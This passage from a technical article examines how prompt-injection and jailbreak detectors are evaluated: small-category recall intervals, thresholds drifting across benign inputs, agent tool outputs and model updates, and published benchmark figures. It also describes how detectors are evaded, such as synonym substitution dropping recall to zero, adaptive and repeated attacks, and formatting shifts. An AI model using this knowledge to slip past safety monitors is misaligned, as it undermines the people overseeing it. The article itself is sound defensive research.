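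ExpGuard and WildGuard tie at 1% on the paper's "total", which is a macro average of the three domains. When the harmful responses are pooled, ExpGuard detects 454 of 673 (67.5%) and WildGuard detects 440 (65.4%). Neither average is a good reason to choose one detector over the other, because one or two benign responses determine each threshold.

Choi and colleagues also tested the guardrails on public benchmarks. They give no recall at 1% FPR for the 239 prompts from HarmBench, because all are harmful and the FPR is therefore undefined. This is a problem only if each benchmark needs its own threshold. Recall on HarmBench could be computed with a threshold set on benign prompts from elsewhere, just as the shared threshold is used for each invented attack category. Goehausen and Sousa use one threshold for all their datasets, including those that contain only attacks. Reports of recall obtained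 this way should name the benign set used to set the threshold.

### Thin categories in published test sets

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors for agents that operate websites. Its text data has four categories, each with its own benign examples.

| Category | Attacks | Attacks with an explicit instruction | Benign examples | False positives allowed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
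| Emails and messages | 31 | 31 | 173 | 1 |
| Comments and issues | 84 | 84 | 806 | 8 |
| Image captions | 298 | 94 | 226 | 2 |
| Web text | 578 | 392 | 1,502 | 15 |

Even if a detector caught all 31 email attacks, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall would start at 89%. The evidence is probably weaker still, because one attack method produced all 31. Another method produced all 84 comments, so a difference between these two rows could reflect the attack method as much as the place where the text appears.

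Liu and colleagues found that detectors largely fail on attacks without an explicit instruction. A hypothetical detector that catches every attack with an explicit instruction and misses all the others would have a micro average of 601 of 991, or 60.6%. Its macro average would be 74.8%, because the two smallest categories contain only attacks with explicit instructions. The invented test set has the opposite pattern, so a macro average is not always the more cautious choice.

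The OpenAI moderation evaluation set has 1,680 prompts with labels for eight categories, including threatening hate speech and sexual content involving minors. About 520 of these prompts are harmful, judging from the F1 scores and error rates that Choi and colleagues report for eight guardrails. If each harmful prompt had only one label, the categories would average 65 positive examples. At 80% recall, 65 examples give an interval of roughly ±10 points, and smaller categories would have wider intervals.

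Dividing ExpGuard's data by both domain and type of harm would create even smaller categories. Across its training and test sets, 14 of the 39 combinations have fewer than ten examples. Fraud accounts for 76% of the harmful financial examples, so recall on financial content mostly reflects how well a detector catches fraud.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* reports results on 50 synthetic business documents, 30 of them with injections. The combined detector's recall of 73.3% corresponds to 22 of 30 attacks, with a 95% Wilson interval of 55.6% to 85.8%. Its F1 of 81.5% implies two false alarms among the 20 benign documents, or a 10% FPR. With only 20 benign documents, the lowest measurable FPR above zero is 5%, so the set is too small to measure recall at 1% FPR.

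Small samples can still be enough to show large differences. In another test in the same paper, a detector that compares text with known attack phrases caught 19 of 20 attacks. It caught none of 20 when the attacker knew which synonyms it recognised. The 95% Wilson intervals for recall are 76.4% to 99.1% and 0% to 16.1%, so recall almost certainly fell sharply.

### Apparent gains between versions

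Most new versions of a detector bring small changes, and in a small category, catching one or two more attacks can look like progress. The table shows how much recall rises when a new version of the invented detector catches one or six more attacks. Where the current detector misses too few attacks for such a gain, the comparison assumes an earlier version with lower recall.

| Category (invented) | Attacks | One more caught | Six more caught |
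|---|---|---|---|
| Direct overrides | 600 | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 250 | 0.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Encoded attacks | 100 | 1.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Injections in tool outputs | 38 | 2.6 points | 15.8 points |
| Multi-turn attacks | 12 | 8.3 points | 50.0 points |

When two versions of a detector run on the same attacks, the new version must catch at least six more than the old one for the gain to reach the usual 5% significance level. Only the attacks on which the versions disagree help to separate them. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements would then all favour the same version 6.3% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. If the new version also misses attacks that the old one caught, it needs more than six new catches.

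A perfect score in a small category also makes later versions look worse. Suppose the true recall on multi-turn attacks is 90%. An equally good version tested on 12 new attacks has a 72% chance of missing at least one, and a single miss would look like a drop of 8.3 points.

Retraining a detector also changes its scores. Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard three times with different random seeds, and its F1 on their test responses ranged from 91.4% to 93.3%. A developer who trains one copy of each version cannot tell a two-point improvement from variation between seeds.

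### Merging, withholding and collecting more

Adding the number of examples to a results table takes almost no effort. *harm guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, gives guardrail results to as many as seven decimal places but has no column for the number of items. It lists an FPR of 0.0175439 on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with words typical of attacks. That figure could be 1 false alarm in 57 prompts or 5 in 285. The 95% Wilson interval would extend up to 9.3% with 57 prompts and 4.0% with 285. A count such as "1 of 57" would be shorter than the seven decimals and would let readers calculate the interval.

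Merging small categories increases support, but it lets the evaluator influence the reported recall by choosing which categories to merge. Combining the 38 tool-output injections with the 600 direct overrides gives a recall of 552 of 638, or 86.5%, while combining them with the multi-turn attacks gives 24 of 50, or 48.0%. A merging rule written before the test removes this choice. For example, any category with fewer than 30 attacks could join a parent category named in the test plan. The merged recall still depends on the mix of attacks in the new category, so the parent should contain attacks that call for similar defences.

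Setting a minimum number of items for printing percentages is simpler, but any fixed number is somewhat arbitrary. Arawjo's software uses 15 items, while Goehausen and Sousa label datasets with fewer than 200 samples as small but still report them. Their limit counts benign samples too, so a dataset of 500 samples with only ten attacks would carry no warning about its recall. If evaluators counted only attacks toward the 200-sample limit, they would label three of the five invented categories as small.

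The main objection to merging small categories or withholding their results is that the rarest harms may be the most serious. In ExpGuard's combined data, only three of the 12,025 harmful examples across its three specialised domains concern illegal weapons. An evaluator who merged these three into a broad "crime" category could hide a complete failure to detect them.

Even a very small category can suggest that recall is poor. If a detector misses all three attacks in a category, its true recall is unlikely to be 80%, because a detector with 80% recall would miss all three only 0.8% of the time. Catching all three would be weak evidence of good recall, since the same detector would do so 51% of the time. Reporting only categories with at least 50 attacks would have hidden the invented detector's failures on tool outputs, where the upper limit of the recall interval is only 47.5%.

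The objection is a good reason to keep a row for every category, but an evaluator can still leave out the percentage for a small category and print only the counts and interval. A merged category can also appear as an extra row, below the categories it combines.

Collecting more attacks is the only remedy that adds information, and for a serious harm it is usually worth the expense. The evaluator should choose which categories to expand by their importance and size, not by how poor their results look. Otherwise, the new data will correct categories that scored low by chance but not those that reached 100% by chance.

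### The invented results, with their uncertainty

The completed table omits percentages for categories with fewer than 30 attacks. The category intervals use the Wilson formula, with the threshold fixed at 0.93 and the attacks treated as independent. The 95% intervals are for reading one row chosen in advance, while the 99% intervals are for rows picked out after seeing all five.

Overall recall appears twice, with one interval for the frozen threshold and a wider one for a true FPR of 1%. Both apply only to the test set's mix of attacks.

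| Invented test set | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct overrides | 540 of 600 | 90.0% | 87.3% to 92.2% | 86.4% to 92.7% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 190 of 250 | 76.0% | 70.3% to 80.9% | 68.4% to 82.2% |
| Encoded attacks | 46 of 100 | 46.0% | 36.6% to 55.7% | 33.8% to 58.7% |
| Injections in tool outputs | 12 of 38 | 31.6% | 19.1% to 47.5% | 16.2% to 52.4% |
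| Multi-turn attacks | 12 of 12 | not given | 75.8% to 100% | 64.4% to 100% |
| **All attacks, threshold 0.93** | **800 of 1,000** | **80.0%** | **77.4% to 82.4%** | |
| **All attacks, true FPR of 1%** | **800 of 1,000** | **80.0%** | **76.1% to 83.9%** | |
| **Benign prompts (FPR)** | **20 of 2,000** | **1.0%** | **0.6% to 1.5%** | |

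## Whether a reported operating point holds on other inputs

The intervals in the completed table account only for random variation in which prompts the evaluator drew, and would be just as narrow if live inputs were of a different kind. Different benign inputs change the FPR, and different attacks change recall. If a detector reads the internal states of the model it protects, replacing that model can also change both rates on the same prompts.

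### Different benign inputs

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how the FPR changes when prompts from real users replace a curated dataset. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions, then ran the detectors on benign prompts that people had typed into chatbots. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known benign and malicious prompts. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real users' prompts in one dataset, depending on which of four language models supplied the representations. Sampling error in a threshold set on 200 prompts would rarely push the true FPR above about 9%, so most of the excess must come from the change of source.

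The low threshold had also inflated the detectors' recall. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on real users' prompts instead, the false-positive rate came closer to the target, but recall was poor for some types of jailbreak, even where AUC was high.

False alarms can increase much more when harmless prompts resemble attacks. *PIDS-Bench* includes "hard" benign prompts that discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour without trying to override anything. The table shows how often a fine-tuned DeBERTa model (a small language model often used for classification) flags each kind of benign prompt at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over five training runs.

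| Benign prompts | FPR |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test prompts | 1.2% |
| Hard, from public chat and instruction datasets (872) | 31% |
| Hard, written for the benchmark (600) | 48% |
| All hard prompts (1,472) | 38% |

Wrong labels explain little of this, because two annotators agreed on whether the prompt was benign for 199 of 200 sampled prompts. Changing the threshold doesn't help much. In one training run, 32% of the hard prompts scored 0.9 or higher, as if they were obvious attacks. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 95% or more on the ordinary test data, the lowest FPR on the public hard prompts averaged 22.6%. Training on extra hard examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts written for the benchmark but left most of those on the public prompts.

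The 38% is a stress-test result and should not be expected in live traffic. To estimate a live rate, an operator needs to know what share of benign traffic resembles the hard prompts. If 5% resembles the public hard prompts and the rest is ordinary, the FPR is 0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 31.4% = 2.7%, more than twice the rate on ordinary prompts. For a chatbot that answers computer security questions, where the share might be half, the FPR would be about 16%.

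Subject matter alone can also change the false-positive rate. The simplest detector in *PIDS-Bench*, which uses word frequencies, flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts and no medical ones at the same threshold.

### Replaying an agent's tool calls

An agent's tools return records, lists and short confirmations instead of prose. Liu tested fifteen downloadable injection detectors on such outputs. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails at its default threshold, but 30.1% of tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks.

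These false-positive rates are only meaningful if the outputs really are harmless. Liu made sure of this by using the correct sequence of tool calls that both benchmarks supply for each task:

1. Run those calls in an environment with no attacks, without involving a language model. Every output is then benign.
2. Place an attack where an outsider could have written text, such as a calendar entry, and run the same calls again.
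3. Label an output as injected if it differs from the output of the same call in step 1.

Liu first tried to find injected outputs by searching for the attack's text. This failed because AgentDojo re-wraps long text, so every output with one of the attack templates got a benign label. Errors like that make a detector's FPR look higher than it is.

τ-bench has no built-in place for attacks, so Liu added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The attack texts came from a separate benchmark, InjecAgent. The third test used BIPIA, an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Liu set a separate threshold for each detector on each benchmark.

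| Detector | Recall at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| TestSavant | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard has the highest recall of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA (95% bootstrap interval 93.1% to 96.1%) but ranks thirteenth on AgentDojo (0.0% to 4.4%). Both intervals are narrow, but neither could be used to predict recall on the other benchmark. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of AgentDojo's injections but also flags 20% of the benign outputs, including a message confirming a password update, which scores 1.00. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging nearly all benign outputs also misses nearly all the attacks.

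Of the 105 pairs of detectors, 53 are in the same order on AgentDojo and BIPIA, and 52 are in the opposite order. Kendall's rank correlation, the difference between these counts divided by the total, is 0.01. It is 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and none of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. Small differences in the AgentDojo column also deserve little weight, because the fixed false-positive rate allows only five false alarms among its 585 benign outputs, and some of those outputs are probably copies.

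False alarms were more consistent. The rank correlation between the detectors' default FPRs on AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67. Measuring false alarms on one agent's outputs therefore gives a team some idea of which detectors will raise many false alarms on another's, but much less idea of which will catch the attacks.

### Training data and kinds of attack

PIGuard's training data explains its 95.1% recall on BIPIA. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in that data, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. The 95.1% covers only attacks from the other half, none of which appeared in PIGuard's training data. Including the training half raises recall only to 97.9%, so memorised attack strings account for little of the result. But the attacks in both halves come from the same source and are embedded in the same kinds of emails and tables, so the test is easy for a detector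 trained on either half.

PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the others. The second figure is based on only nine attacks, so training on the 53 could still have slightly improved their detection.

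Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. Horizon-Labs supports this, since its training sets contain instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, and it has the highest recall on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no text from any of the three benchmarks in the five most relevant training sets. But Sheltron caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections, although its documentation says that it too was trained on agent inputs. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough data to check, and Liu's search could find only exact copies, so the explanation is plausible but not well tested.

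BIPIA sorts its attacks into five groups, and recall varies widely between them. The hardest to detect are "task-irrelevant" attacks, which ask the model to do a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other method in the comparison caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of "task-relevant" attacks, which change how the model answers the user's own question, but only 16% of attacks in one of the two groups of attacks on code. Liu's prompted Qwen judge showed the reverse pattern, catching 1% of the task-relevant attacks and 61% of the attacks in that code group. Liu tried only one prompt, and the judge might have missed different attacks with another.

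### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

One false alarm can end an agent's task, because the system either drops the output or stops to ask a person. Liu therefore counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its benign outputs. These are the results at the default thresholds:

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
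|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

AgentDojo's tasks have 3.5 outputs on average. If every task had that many and false alarms were independent, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard would each block about 71% of tasks. That estimate is close for ProtectAI v2 but about 11 points too high for PIGuard, whose false alarms must be concentrated in fewer tasks.

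The format of a tool output also affects the FPR. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% and left its recall almost unchanged. Sheltron accepts a label for the text's source, and changing this label from "other" to "tool result" lowered its FPR on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. An engineer who changes how tool outputs are formatted should therefore measure the FPR again. Neither change raised recall at 1% FPR by much. PIGuard's rose only to 3.0%, and Sheltron's on AgentDojo was lower with the "tool result" label.

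Liu set every 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used for the results, which favours the detectors. *Confidently Wrong* instead sets thresholds for ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 at a 1% FPR on 399 ordinary harmless prompts, then applies them unchanged to other sets of attacks. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the attack set. The missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or less, so a reviewer who checked only borderline scores would have found few of them.

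Both agent benchmarks are also simulations with tidy synthetic records. Real web pages and documents are messier, and formatting alone can change the FPR substantially, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for a deployed agent.

### A new model under an old threshold

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. When a developer replaces that model, the same prompt produces different activations and gets a different score, even though the probe and its threshold are unchanged.

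Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a probe's FPR changed across 16 publicly released model updates. They trained each probe on the old model, set its threshold for a 1% FPR, and then ran it on the new model with the same test prompts. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The FPR at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven.

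In the worst case, replacing the raw Mistral-7B model with an instruction-tuned version raised the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so anyone tracking only recall would have thought the detector had improved. A later update to the same model reduced the FPR by about 95% and recall from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUC hardly changed in either case, and its largest change in any of the 18 comparisons was 0.0058.

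An update that raises every score by the same amount keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but more benign prompts reach the old threshold. Suppose an update shifted the invented detector's scores so that 100 benign prompts, rather than 20, reached the threshold of 0.93. The detector would then have 92% recall at 5% FPR, which is another point on its original curve, but its documentation would still report a 1% FPR. In Shire and Kim's data, both the average and the spread of the benign scores changed. Together, these two changes accounted for the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of cases in their second group of updates.

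Eight of the ten large increases occurred in the first group, where most updates replaced a raw model with its instruction-tuned version. The nine updates in the second group were later training stages or new releases of models that could already follow instructions, and the FPR at least doubled in only two of them. Upgrading from one chat model to the next is more like the updates in the second group. But the two groups also differed in how the prompts were formatted, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

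To correct the FPR after a model update, the operator can keep the benign prompts that set the original threshold, score them again with the new model, and set a new threshold. In the nine comparisons of the first group, doing this with 1,000 stored prompts gave average FPRs between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, with no new labels. These are averages over many random divisions of the data, so any single threshold still has the sampling error that comes with 1,000 prompts. Resetting the threshold also doesn't guarantee the old recall. In the worst case above, recall was 35.1% at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

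If a detector reads only the user's text, its scores don't depend on the model behind it. If it also screens that model's responses, a new model gives it different text to score. The operator can use the same stored prompts to check the threshold after upgrading the detector itself.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

Benchmark attacks are fixed before the test begins, but a live attacker who is refused can try something else. Attackers tend to drop attempts that fail and to repeat and share those that succeed, so the mix of attacks drifts towards those the detector misses. Recall on the original attacks is therefore an upper bound on recall against people who adapt to the detector, and Liu describes all of the recall figures above this way. The bound doesn't apply to casual attackers who have never thought about the detector, because they may be easier to catch than a benchmark's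 attacks.

Repeated attempts help an attacker even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If the invented detector caught each attempt with an independent 80% probability, an attacker who tried five times would get through at least once 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The FPR doesn't have this weakness, because ordinary users aren't trying to trigger the detector.

Recall can also overstate how much protection a detector adds, because the protected model refuses many harmful requests by itself. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors at a 1% FPR and found that they caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. An evaluator can check for this by running the test attacks on the model without the detector and reporting recall separately for the attacks that succeed.

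### Prompt Guard 2's published figures

*Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, Meta's documentation for the larger of its two Prompt Guard 2 detectors, reports recall at 1% FPR for both. Meta measured recall on a private set of English jailbreaks, using datasets it had kept out of training. Liu's results for both detectors are much lower.

| Test, recall at 1% FPR | Larger model (86M) | Smaller model (22M) |
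|---|---|---|
| Meta's private jailbreak benchmark | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| AgentDojo | 69.4% | 60.9% |
| τ-bench | 57.9% | 60.8% |
| BIPIA | 10.4% | 31.7% |

These figures don't show that Meta's are wrong, because Meta tested jailbreaks, while Liu tested injections in tool outputs, emails, tables and code. The two also define an attack differently. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, and Meta dropped the first version's "injection" label because it found that objective too broad to be useful. Many of BIPIA's attacks ask for an unrelated task, so the detector may be doing what Meta intended when it lets them through. Even so, an operator who needs to stop such attacks has a detector that catches 10% or 32% of them.

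The smaller model also has higher recall than the larger one on τ-bench and BIPIA, the reverse of Meta's ranking. The three-point gap on τ-bench could easily be chance, but the 21-point gap on BIPIA is too large for that.

Meta also reports results on AgentDojo, where the larger model prevented 81.2% of attacks and the smaller one 78.4%. Meta allowed a 3% loss in the agent's usefulness instead of fixing the FPR at 1%, so these figures are not comparable with Liu's 69.4% and 60.9%. In both sets of results, Prompt Guard 2 is still far better than ProtectAI's detector on this benchmark.

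Meta's claim that a new training method reduces false alarms on unfamiliar inputs is better supported. At the default threshold, Liu found that the two models flagged at most 0.6% of AgentDojo's benign outputs, none of τ-bench's, and at most 0.3% of ordinary text. The exception is text about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, the larger model at its default threshold flagged 15.2% of the hard benign prompts and caught only 36.9% of the attacks in the ordinary test set.

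Meta warns that Prompt Guard 2's detection can vary with the benign and malicious inputs it receives, and that attackers may find ways around it. Meta recommends fine-tuning the detector on data from the application where it will run. Neither the published 97.5% nor any existing threshold would apply to the fine-tuned detector.
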